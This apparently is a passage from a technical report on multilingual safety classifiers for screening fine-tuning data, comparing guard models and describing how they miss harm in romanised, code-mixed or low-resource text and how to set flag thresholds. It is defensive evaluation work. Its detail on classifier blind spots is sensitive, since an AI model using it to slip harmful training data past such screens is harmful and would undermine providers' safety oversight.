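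The Urdu results in *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) appear to contradict these findings, but they measure how consistent a model's labels are, not how accurate. The paper compared how five models labelled social media posts in the original and in English translation, and found that labels changed least often for romanised and mixed-language posts. A model that misses the same hateful post in both versions would still count as consistent. The comparison also uses only one romanised dataset and one mixed dataset.

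In the Bengali experiment, code-switching lowered the average F1 of six general-purpose models by only 2.4 points, compared with 7.8 for romanisation. The drop was similar whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu. However, a program made the mixed text by replacing individual words and leaving the rest in Bengali script. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) notes that people usually write informal Hindi-English mixtures entirely in Latin letters, so real mixtures may be much harder to classify.

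To tell whether language mixing or romanised spelling is causing the failures, an owner can write each sentence in four versions, using one language or a mix, in the native script or in Latin letters. If the classifier does no worse on the mixed version in Latin letters than on the single-language version in Latin letters, the spelling is the problem.

### Harms with no English counterpart

During the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people used the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots") to incite hatred. By 2022 they had switched to words from a popular song. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), a study of how experts build tools to detect harmful content, reports this example from a Swahili researcher. A classifier that wasn't trained on this history would label a correct English translation about removing "spots" as harmless.

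Kabir and colleagues' data includes 108 test prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, covering crimes such as certificate forgery and *hundi*, an informal system for transferring money. General-purpose models responded appropriately to 53.9% of these prompts, compared with 68% to 83% for prompts from the other sources. The models gave only 9.0% of the Bangladeshi prompts the right severity label, but this is weaker evidence because it exaggerates the effect of local content. Of the 108 prompts, 88 were in the most severe class, which the models usually rated too low whatever the source.

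If the classifier also misses a harm in English translation, it probably lacks the local knowledge needed to recognize it. The owner can then add a sentence explaining the local reference and run the classifier again. The owner should also add similar notes to harmless examples, to check whether the classifier flags any text that mentions violence or crime.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a statistical model to separate prompts that are hard in one language from languages that are hard in general. They studied refusals by chat models, but the method could also be applied to classifiers. They estimated the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

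σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ its adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ the extra difficulty of the language, and τ the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. Suppose θ is 2, β is 1, α is 1 and δ is 0. Then the model responds safely 73% of the time in English, where γ and τ are zero. If γ is 0.5 and τ is 1.5 in Swahili, the rate falls to 27%, and three quarters of the added difficulty is specific to that prompt.

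The researchers fitted the model to 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced very high τ values. Native speakers also identified some difficult prompts that were perfectly translated but depended on a culturally specific idea.

### Interviews with 22 experts

Shahid and colleagues' interviews with 22 experts help explain why these gaps persist. Most of the experts worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Twelve worked or studied in academia, and four came from safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

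The academics said they could no longer get the data they needed. Meta, X and Reddit had restricted access to users' posts, and TikTok offered research access only in the United States and Europe. Some researchers collected posts by hand, and others gave up. A classifier's developers may therefore have no recent examples of hateful posts in Swahili, even though such posts are common online.

Several experts blamed company priorities. A former Meta employee said the safety team "prioritized the US" because most revenue came from Western markets. Another practitioner said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Quechua specialists criticised companies for relying on old Bible translations, and one said Google had asked them to help without pay.

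The experts also described problems with tools designed around English. Stemmers, which reduce words to their roots, can turn a Tamil word for nipples into the word for "sprout" and so hide sexual harassment. Tokenisers split Quechua words in places that break up their meaning. Language detectors often label romanised or mixed-language text as English, so a screen that chooses its classifier or cut-off by language could use the wrong one. An owner can check for this by running the detector on texts whose language is known.

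The study gives evidence about how companies and researchers produce data, but it didn't measure how much each problem affects accuracy. Some complaints apply mainly to older systems. For example, guard models based on large language models don't normally use stemmers, though they do use tokenisers of the kind the experts criticised. Shahid and colleagues trace the problems to the colonial suppression of languages and argue that more data alone won't solve them.

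### Words and behaviour

Sabadin and colleagues offer a broader explanation, arguing that classifiers react to vocabulary, while harm depends on what a message is used to do. An unknown adult who writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a child may be grooming them, but an older sibling might write the same thing about a surprise present. A classifier that relies on alarming words will miss the adult's message and may flag harmless text that contains them. The researchers expect behaviours such as asking for secrecy or demanding money to be easier to recognise across languages than the words people use for them.

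They tested whether five systems could rank hateful statements without slurs above harmless text that resembles hate, such as a post quoting an insult in order to condemn it. The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. These are some of the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
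| English | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The last column shows how accurately individual speakers labelled the texts, as the average of their accuracy on hateful texts and their accuracy on harmless ones. The systems scored reliably lower than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers themselves labelled 55% of the harmless texts as hateful.

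The English results best support the claim about vocabulary. The toxicity classifier was close to chance in English, and PolyGuard flagged 61% of the harmless English texts, so a shortage of data in the language can't fully explain these failures. The near-chance results in Arabic and romanised Hindi are more ambiguous, because a guard model that handles those languages poorly would fail in the same way.

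The experiment doesn't test whether behaviour is easier to recognise across languages. It covers only hate speech, and Sabadin and colleagues say no suitable test sets exist for grooming, coercion or scams. The hateful and harmless texts also weren't matched pairs, so they may differ in more than behaviour. A stronger test would vary behaviour and vocabulary separately in each language and check which one changes the classifier's decisions.

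The argument is still a useful warning for fine-tuning data, because instructions for tax fraud may contain no alarming words and a refusal may repeat the harmful request in full.

### How far more data and larger models help

The competing view is that these failures come mostly from a shortage of data and capability, which developers can fix. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) found that a small amount of data in the target language was enough for strong hate-speech detection in five languages, and that each further addition helped much less.

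Kabir and colleagues' small classifier is even more encouraging. Trained on all three forms of about 7,200 Bengali prompts, it missed at most 1.0% of the unsafe prompts in any form. It probably wouldn't do as well on prompts from other sources, because its training and test prompts came from the same six sources, and the shop complaints made most of the safe ones easy to recognise.

More capable models also tend to have smaller gaps between languages. In the Urdu study, GPT-4o labelled 2.4% of posts harmful in English but harmless in Urdu, compared with 9.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. However, Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 61 chat model configurations gave harmful answers most often in English, including every version of Grok they tested.

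Larger models help some languages more than others. Across nine of the eleven languages Sabadin and colleagues tested, average AUROC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard did no better in either, although its training data included both languages. The Hindi data may have been in the native script, which could explain the poor result in romanised Hindi but not the one in Arabic.

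More data and larger models can probably close much of the gap if the new data matches how people write. Data in the wrong script helped little in Bengali, and translated data lowered performance in Tamil. A larger model or one trained on more translated English examples still won't reliably recognize a new Kenyan code word.

### A worked diagnosis

Running the classifier on the same texts in the native script, in romanised form and in English translation narrows down the cause:

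| Native script | Romanised | English | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | Low | High | Too little exposure to romanised text |
| Low | Low | High | Too little text in the language, or poor labels |
| Low | High | High | Fragmentation of the native script |
| Low | Low | Low | An unfamiliar type of harm, or a weak classifier |
| High | High | Low | A translation that lost the harmful meaning |

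People should check the translations. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed its label for 12.0% of a sample of 125 Urdu posts when Google translated them into English, and for 24.8% when a weaker translation model did.

Suppose a company tests its classifier on 400 harmful training pairs in Tamil. Half are translations from a shared English set, and Tamil speakers wrote the rest. The company prepares all three versions of each pair and uses the same cut-off throughout. These invented figures show how many it catches:

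| Harmful pairs | Tamil script | Romanised Tamil | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the English set (200) | 168 (84%) | 94 (47%) | 186 (93%) |
| Written by Tamil speakers (200) | 122 (61%) | 66 (33%) | 136 (68%) |

In Tamil script, recall is 23 points lower on the pairs that Tamil speakers wrote. The main cause is probably the content of the pairs, because the gap is 25 points in English. Without the English result, the Tamil gap would suggest that the classifier was trained on translated text.

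Recall on the pairs written by Tamil speakers is 33%, 60 points below the best result in the table, 93%. About 25 points of that gap come from the change in content, 7 from moving from English to Tamil script, and 28 from romanisation.

Because the texts are the same in each version, the company can use McNemar's test to check whether a difference might be due to chance. If b pairs are caught only in one version and c only in the other, it calculates

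(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose that, in the English set, the classifier catches 80 pairs only in Tamil script and 6 only in romanised form. The result is 62, so the effect of romanisation is clear. Suppose also that, among the pairs written by Tamil speakers, it catches 30 only in English and 16 only in Tamil script. The result is 3.7, so the 7-point difference could be chance.

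The company runs two more checks to narrow the diagnosis. First, it adds a short explanatory note to each of the 64 pairs that the classifier missed in English. The classifier then catches 45 of them, with no increase in false alarms on harmless pairs given similar notes, so a lack of local knowledge explains most of those misses. Second, the company asks the underlying model to sort harmless messages by topic, and the model gets 91% right in Tamil script and 86% in romanised Tamil. The model can evidently read romanised Tamil, so the classifier's labelled examples probably included too little of it.

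## Choosing or training a classifier with wider coverage

A company that knows why its classifier misses harm in Tamil can look for one with better coverage or train its own. Most developers widen coverage by translating English safety data into more languages. Others train on a few languages and rely on transfer to the rest, build a classifier for one region, or use a general-purpose model to classify each example.

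There is no strong published evidence that any of these approaches works for screening training pairs in low-resource languages. Developers often claim support for many more languages than they test, and the tests that cover the most languages use only prompts. Qwen3Guard's developers list 119 languages but tested prompts in about 40 and responses in 17, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. The most promising results in individual languages come from classifiers trained on local text, although the classifiers' own developers did most of the testing.

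### Translating English safety data

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained models of 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters to label whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response refuses the request. To build the training data, they started with an English dataset of prompts and responses and combined its labels with verdicts from several models. They then translated the examples into 16 languages and copied the English labels to the translations. This gave them 1.47 million examples, and they added 430,000 real conversations in many languages.

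Copying labels works only if the translation preserves the harm. The team had three people check 50 examples in each language. The majority labels for the English and translated versions almost always matched, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Individual annotators agreed much less, with an alpha of 0.46. Disagreement about what counts as harmful therefore caused more uncertainty than translation did.

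On its developers' own 17-language test, PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 87.1 for harmful prompts but 74.1 for harmful responses. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), a paper by rival developers, reports similar results in Arabic. On five English tests translated into Arabic for the paper, this version had an average F1 of 81 and the 8-billion one 83, slightly above their English scores. PolyGuard did worse on harder tests: it was not far above chance on Sabadin and colleagues' test of Arabic hate speech without slurs, and it missed 60% of Kabir and colleagues' unsafe prompts in romanised Bengali, a language outside its 17.

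#### Qwen3Guard's 119 languages

The figure of 119 is the number of languages that the underlying Qwen3 model supports. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers translated safety data into only 15 additional languages. Their widest test is RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts for measuring toxicity detection. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Language | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose |
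|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.2 | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Russian | 91.3 | 91.9 | 68.0 |
| Arabic | 84.9 | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Indonesian | 74.6 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Average of 30 others | 78.6 | 83.9 | 43.9 |

At least 22 of the 30 other languages are missing from PolyGuard's training data, so its score of 78.6 is good evidence that a classifier can work in languages it wasn't trained on. But RTP-LX mostly tests for insults, hate and similar language, so a classifier that recognises a Swahili insult may still miss Swahili instructions for tax fraud.

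A classifier's score in a language can depend heavily on the test. Qwen3Guard had more training data in Indonesian than in French but scored 15 points lower in Indonesian. PolyGuard, which had no Indonesian training data, showed almost the same gap. The Indonesian part of the test may be harder or labeled to different standards.

The loose mode, which treats "controversial" text as safe, also reduced performance far more in other languages than in English. A provider that chose this mode to reduce false alarms in English could lose much of its protection in other languages.

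An outside check suggests that Qwen3Guard's accuracy on responses also varies by language. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared human labels with those of "Qwen Guard", presumably Qwen3Guard, on replies to 50 harmful prompts per language. The labels matched for all 50 replies in Korean, 43 each in Bengali and Telugu, and 35 in Swahili. With so few replies, the true rate in Swahili could be from 56% to 81%, still well below Korean. The annotators read the replies in Korean translation, so translation errors may explain some of the difference.

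#### Nemotron's written policies

Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA took a narrower approach in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 12 languages. The model classifies the prompt and response together and can follow a policy written by its user. On PolyGuard's test, its F1 score ranged from 78.1 in Thai to 84.6 in English for prompts, and from 72.8 in Japanese to 77.2 in English for responses.

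On another test, LinguaSafe, it also did about as well in Vietnamese and Russian, which weren't among the 12 languages, as in English. Vietnamese and Russian both have plenty of text, so this is weak evidence of how well it would do in Hausa or Khmer.

The developers report that their classifier averaged 84.7 on multilingual responses, compared with 81.7 for Qwen3Guard. That lead comes entirely from two versions of Aegis, a dataset that some of the same researchers helped create. On PolyGuard's test, which other researchers made, Qwen3Guard scored higher, 78 to 75.

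The written policy could be useful for a data screen because it lets a provider specify, for example, that a violent message paired with the label "violent" is acceptable. But Singh and colleagues don't report results for custom policies by language, so a provider would need to test its policy in each language it screens.

#### HaloGuard's false alarms

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 46 languages, including seven African ones. For each type of harmful prompt, the developers generated a harmless prompt with similar vocabulary. For instance, they might pair a request for help making malware with one for help detecting it.

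In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned that text in non-Latin letters was probably harmful, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They then translated both twins, which reduced the problem but didn't solve it. These are the error rates by language group for the 4-billion-parameter version:

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
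|---|---|---|
| European | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| English | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The last two rows probably cover only Thai and Hindi. The published averages match a test with one language from each group, as in PolyGuard's 17-language test, and the seven African languages have no scores. If a customer's harmless Hindi prompts were as difficult as those in the test, a file of 1,000 would produce about 600 false flags.

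The developers' own figures don't support their explanation that these two groups had too few harmful examples. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 26.7% of the European data, yet European languages had the fewest false alarms.

Translation also failed in ways that are easy to miss. One model refused in Swahili to translate a prompt, and an English-language filter let the refusal into the data as a translation. Another model's Yoruba output often fell into repetitive loops. The team used a separate model to check whether translations kept their harmful meaning, but it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review had found accurate. The team therefore turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which left fewer safeguards in languages where translation is least reliable.

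HaloGuard's developers also re-graded part of their English test. They judged that 77% of the apparent misses they reviewed were labelling errors, and correcting these cut the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some corrections seem fair, such as relabelling "Tell me a joke about men" as safe. But the developers were grading their own classifier against their own rules, so the original 9.5% is a better basis for comparison.

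HaloGuard 1.0 classifies only prompts, so it can't screen a full training pair. Its successor, HaloGuard 2.0, also classifies responses, though less reliably in Hindi than in English.

### Training on a few languages and relying on transfer

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages with training data in only 13. They built their classifier on XLM-R, a model pretrained on ordinary text in all 100, in these steps:

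1. They translated a set of harmful prompts into the 100 languages.
2. They ran each translated prompt through XLM-R, which produces a list of numbers (a vector) for every token, and averaged these into one vector per prompt.
3. They averaged the prompt vectors in each language to get one point per language.
4. They used k-means, a standard grouping method, to sort the 100 points into eight groups.
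5. They picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese.
6. They translated about 30,000 labelled examples from Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset, into the other 12 languages.
7. They added an output layer to XLM-R with two labels, safe and unsafe, and trained the whole model on the combined data.

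K-means chooses the groups to minimise the sum over all languages of

‖c − μ‖²

where c is a language's point and μ is the average of the points in its group. Two languages therefore tend to share a group if XLM-R represents the same prompts similarly in both. The explanation for using eight groups is unclear. Bansal and Mishra say that inertia, the sum above, was at its maximum with eight, but it is always largest with a single group.

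The larger version of the classifier has 560 million parameters. These are its F1 scores in English and in the 11 languages that Bansal and Mishra kept out of its safety training:

| Language | Average of six tests | Aegis 2.0 | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 86.3 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 |
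| Marathi | 85.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 82.6 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.0 | 82.4 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 83.6 | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |

The averages, which show almost no loss in transfer, are misleading because three of the six tests contain only harmful prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on those three and 66.7 on JBB-Behaviors, where half the prompts are harmful. On JBB-Behaviors, the larger version scored only slightly more than 66.7 in Thai, and the smaller version scored less, with 62.4 in Thai and 66.4 in Hausa.

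Classifiers still seem to transfer between related languages. A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi, while one trained on machine-translated Sindhi scored 85.6. On Assamese, the Hindi classifier scored 83.9 and the one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. Adding translated data for every small language may therefore not be worth the effort, at least when the translations are no better than those used here.

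Whether the grouping method matters is less clear. Bansal and Mishra didn't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random. Training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points on Indic languages, but training on Chinese beat training on Hindi by only 0.8 points on East and Southeast Asian languages. Training on both gave the highest average in each region but lowered the scores on Aegis 2.0 and JBB-Behaviors, which would be expected if the classifier simply flagged more text.

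Both the training data and the six non-English tests are machine-translated. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, whose texts are not translations, the larger version scored 56.8, while DuoGuard, another small guard model, scored 76.6. Transfer to a language also depends on XLM-R having been trained on it, and its 100 training languages don't include Yoruba or Twi.

### Building for one region

A regional developer can collect text that people in the region write, which matters most where they mix languages or use local slang. *LionGuard 2*, built by Singapore's government technology agency, shows how cheaply a classifier can be built from such text. The developers labelled about 26,000 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums, using three general-purpose models whose judgements best matched those of six people. They then used an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a vector that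 represents its meaning, and trained a small network on the embeddings. The network occupies 3.2 megabytes and takes about a minute to train on an ordinary processor.

According to *LionGuard 2*, training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English safety data alone. Using both gave 81.5. The tests were also largely local, so these results show the value of matching the training data to the text being screened.

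These are some of the F1 scores in Singlish and on three Tamil tests:

| Classifier | Singlish, RabakBench | Tamil, RabakBench | Tamil, SGHateCheck | Tamil, SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 75.3 | 30.1 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 63.5 | 71.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 77.9 |

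LionGuard 2 was far ahead in Singlish but not in Tamil. Its RabakBench scores in Chinese and Malay were 78.4 and 87.8, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. Its training data contained no texts written wholly in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, so its performance in those languages came mostly from the embeddings. Replacing OpenAI's embedding model with one of Cohere's cut the Tamil score to 3.8.

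The table also gives some of the absolute scores missing from OpenAI's account of its 40-language test. With a cut-off of 0.5, OpenAI's classifier caught very little harmful text in Tamil, though a lower cut-off might catch more. Rival developers ran this comparison, and one of them also helped create RabakBench, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

#### FanarGuard in Arabic

FanarGuard is better suited to training pairs because the Qatar Computing Research Institute trained it on prompts and responses together. It gives each pair one score for safety and another for fit with Arab cultural norms, both from 1 to 5. A response saying that frog meat is fine to eat could score high on safety but low on cultural fit. A company screening for harmful fine-tuning would probably use only the safety score.

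To train FanarGuard, a 2-billion-parameter classifier, Fatehkia and colleagues translated English safety data into Arabic and had several general-purpose models score the prompt-response pairs. They used Google Translate because language models often refused to translate harmful text. On Arabic versions of five public tests, FanarGuard had an average F1 of 82. PolyGuard, which has four times as many parameters, scored 83, Llama Guard 3 scored 76, and WildGuard, which is aimed mainly at English, scored 57. The tests were machine-translated, so they don't measure how well FanarGuard handles Arabic dialects or Arabic typed in Latin letters.

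#### UnityAI-Guard in six Indian languages

Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025), in *UnityAI-Guard*, gathered about 568,000 training texts from news channels and other online sources in Hindi, Telugu, Marathi, Urdu, Punjabi and Tamil. Two native speakers per language checked a further 5,000 texts for testing. These are the results for their largest model, with 8 billion parameters. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall:

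| Language | F1 | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 89.2 | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Urdu | 87.5 | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Telugu | 87.0 | 21.0% | 2.7% |
| Hindi | 86.0 | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| Punjabi | 81.2 | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| Tamil | 78.6 | 26.0% | 14.3% |

The model has almost the same F1 in Urdu and Telugu, but it misses more than twice as many toxic texts in Telugu and flags six times as many harmless ones in Urdu. A provider using it would need to treat the two languages differently.

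The labels are a bigger problem for screening training data. The team automatically labeled any text containing certain words as toxic, which encourages a classifier to rely on those words. UnityAI-Guard is therefore better suited to finding abusive messages in a dataset than to judging what a model would learn from a training pair.

### Using a general-purpose model

The screen's owner can use a general-purpose model without supplying safety training data. The model can read the whole training pair along with a policy that explains when harmful words are acceptable. Such models generally beat the guard models in Azime and colleagues' African-language test, but they had no clear advantage in Kabir and colleagues' Bengali test.

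Singh and colleagues offer a useful comparison because they built Nemotron by fine-tuning Gemma 3-4B, a general-purpose model, and also tested Gemma without that training. These are the F1 scores on PolyGuard's test:

| Language | Prompts: Gemma | Prompts: Nemotron | Responses: Gemma | Responses: Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.9 | 84.6 | 66.9 | 77.2 |
| Arabic | 77.7 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 76.7 |
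| Hindi | 76.6 | 80.7 | 69.6 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 72.8 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 74.4 |
| Korean | 75.6 | 78.9 | 69.9 | 74.7 |

Across all 12 languages, safety training added 2 to 6 points on prompts but 5 to 11 on responses. A test on prompts alone would therefore underestimate how much safety training would help a small general-purpose model screen prompt-response pairs.

Small models can also fail almost completely in some languages. Before training, UnityAI-Guard's 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 73.6 in Hindi but 19.2 in Tamil. Much larger models did far better on Abdullahi and colleagues' test of African-language dialogues.

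Fatehkia and colleagues found that FanarGuard, a trained classifier, could judge cultural fit better than large general-purpose models. Its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.79 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.91 for the general-purpose models. But the 0.91 is an average across models used individually, while FanarGuard was trained on their combined scores. Those combined scores might have been as close to the human ratings as FanarGuard's.

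Many guard models, including PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, LionGuard 2 and FanarGuard, learned at least partly from labels that general-purpose models assigned. They can inherit those models' blind spots, such as a local code word that none of the labelling models recognised.

The main drawback of a large general-purpose model is its running cost. Suppose a file has 10,000 training pairs of 400 tokens each, and the policy and instructions add 600 tokens to every request. That makes 10 million input tokens, which would cost $20 at $2 per million. Nemotron took about 33 milliseconds per text on one high-end graphics processor, so it could check the same number of similar texts in under six minutes, even one at a time. To save money, Azime and colleagues tested the paid models with only one prompt.

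### Matching a classifier to a screen

The table below separates the languages that developers list or trained on from those with published results. "Typical error" includes findings from outside tests where they exist.

| Classifier and approach | Languages claimed | Languages tested by developers | Size or cost | Typical error | Use on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (translation) | 17 | 17, plus other public tests | 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Misses harm in romanised text | Good: labels prompts, responses and refusals |
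| Qwen3Guard (translation) | 119 | About 40 for prompts, 17 for responses | 0.6 to 8 billion | Misses more harm in loose mode, especially outside English | Good: labels prompts, responses and refusals |
| Nemotron 3.5 (translation) | 12 | 12, plus a few others | 4 billion | Weaker on responses than prompts | Good: accepts a written policy |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (translation) | 46 | Probably 17, prompts only | 0.8 or 4 billion | Over-flags Hindi and Thai | Poor: ignores responses |
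| CREST (transfer) | 100 | 24 in the main tests | 0.3 or 0.6 billion | Probably over-flags in some unseen languages | Poor: gives one label and reads at most 512 tokens |
| LionGuard 2 (regional) | English, Chinese, Malay, partly Tamil | All four, plus Singlish | Very small, but needs OpenAI embeddings | Less accurate in Tamil | Limited: doesn't judge a response in light of its prompt |
| FanarGuard (regional) | Arabic, English | Both | 0.4 to 4 billion | Not reported separately | Good: scores the prompt and response together |
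| UnityAI-Guard (regional) | 6 | 6 | Up to 8 billion | Misses 9% to 26% of toxic texts | Poor: trained on online comments |
| General-purpose model | Varies | Varies | Highest cost per example | Sometimes gives no verdict | Good if the policy covers pairs and the model knows the language |

A large provider should probably run a guard model that reads whole prompt-response pairs, such as Qwen3Guard or PolyGuard, on every file. The provider could use a strong general-purpose model with a written policy to check doubtful examples and all examples in languages where the guard model tests badly. It also has the resources to fine-tune the guard model on training pairs, including refusals and labelled examples of abuse, which ordinary chat data may not cover well.

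A regional developer will usually benefit more from local data than from a classifier that covers more languages. LionGuard 2's method is an inexpensive way to start if the developer can send text to an embedding service, and an open embedding model can replace OpenAI's if it performs well in the local languages. To screen fine-tuning data, the developer should train on prompt-response pairs, as FanarGuard does, but include text in the scripts and language mixtures that customers use. PolyGuard is a sensible baseline for Arabic, and a new classifier is worth maintaining only if it outperforms PolyGuard.

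A team with one unsupported language should first test two or three general-purpose models on a few hundred pairs in that language. If one works well, the team can use it directly when files are small. Alternatively, the team can have it label several thousand local examples, ask native speakers to correct the labels, and train a small classifier on them. Azime and colleagues' small classifier did well after similar training, at least on text like its training data. If no general-purpose model understands the language, a classifier built on one is unlikely to work. Neither a claim of 100 supported languages nor a good score in a related language is enough to rely on.

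## Setting thresholds and handling poorly covered languages

A provider has to set the classifier score at which the screen flags a record and the number of flags at which it stops the whole file. Counting flags can identify a file that is only 1% harmful if the classifier works well in the file's language, but is almost useless if the classifier is weak in that language.

If the classifier can tell harmful text from harmless text in a language, a few hundred labelled examples in that language are enough to set a reasonable cut-off. If it can't, the most useful options are machine translation and having a speaker of the language read a sample of the file. Refusing every fine-tuning job in a language blocks the harmful files, but also a much larger number of harmless ones.

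### Counting flags in a whole file

Suppose a file has n records, of which k are harmful, and the classifier has recall r and over-flagging rate f. On average it will flag

rk + f(n − k)

records, compared with fn in a clean file of the same size. The difference is k(r − f). If the errors are independent, the number of flags in a clean file varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(nf(1 − f))

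These illustrative figures are for a file of 10,000 records, 100 of them harmful:

| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Over-flagging rate | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Flags in the harmful file | 95 + 99 = 194 | 30 + 495 = 525 |
| Flags in a clean file | 100 | 500 |
| Standard deviation in a clean file | 9.9 | 21.8 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 9.4 | 1.1 |

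If the provider stops any file whose flags exceed the clean average by more than three standard deviations, the limit is about 130 flags for the strong classifier and 565 for the weak one. Fewer than one in 500 clean files would exceed it. The provider would stop the harmful file almost every time with the strong classifier, but only about 3% of the time with the weak one. A hundred harmful examples were enough to damage both models that Poppi and colleagues trained, although those examples made up the whole file.

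In theory, a larger file could make up for the weak classifier's errors. If 1% of the records were harmful, the difference would reach three standard deviations at about 68,000 records. But this assumes that the classifier's errors on different records are independent, which they aren't if they cluster by language, dialect or subject.

Suppose the weak classifier's over-flagging rate averages 5% across honest customers' files but varies from file to file with a standard deviation of two percentage points, because some customers write about medicine and others about football. On 10,000 records, that alone makes the count vary by about 200 flags. The 25 extra flags from the harmful records are too few to detect against this variation, and a larger file doesn't help because the variation grows in proportion to its size.

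Clustering also causes problems when a file mixes languages. Suppose a classifier is strong in English but weak in Amharic, and in a clean file of 9,000 English records and 1,000 Amharic ones, it flags about 90 English records and 50 Amharic ones. A provider that expected 1% of the file to be flagged and set the limit at 130 would reject about four in five such files only because they contain Amharic.

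Counting flags separately for each language fixes this and makes harm easier to detect. If 100 of the Amharic records were harmful, the 25 extra flags would put the count 2.1 standard deviations above the clean average for the whole file, but 3.6 above the clean average for the Amharic records alone. A provider with enough files known to be clean should set the limit from the flag counts in those files, which already include the variation that the formula leaves out.

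### Why one cut-off gives different errors

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often text is harmful, so that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can be well calibrated in English but badly calibrated in another language, and the same cut-off then produces different error rates in the two languages.

In this invented example, scores for each group of texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. Harmful English texts average 2.0 and harmless ones average 0. In Shona, the averages are lower and closer together, at 1.2 for harmful texts and −0.4 for harmless ones.

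| Language | Cut-off | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Shona | 1.0 | 36.9% | 1.0% |
| Shona | 0.6 | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Shona | 0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9% |

Using the English cut-off in Shona misses more than a third of the harmful text, and the low false-alarm rate makes the screen appear to work well. Lowering the cut-off catches much of what was missed. But no cut-off matches both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in English, because the classifier separates harmful from harmless text less well in Shona.

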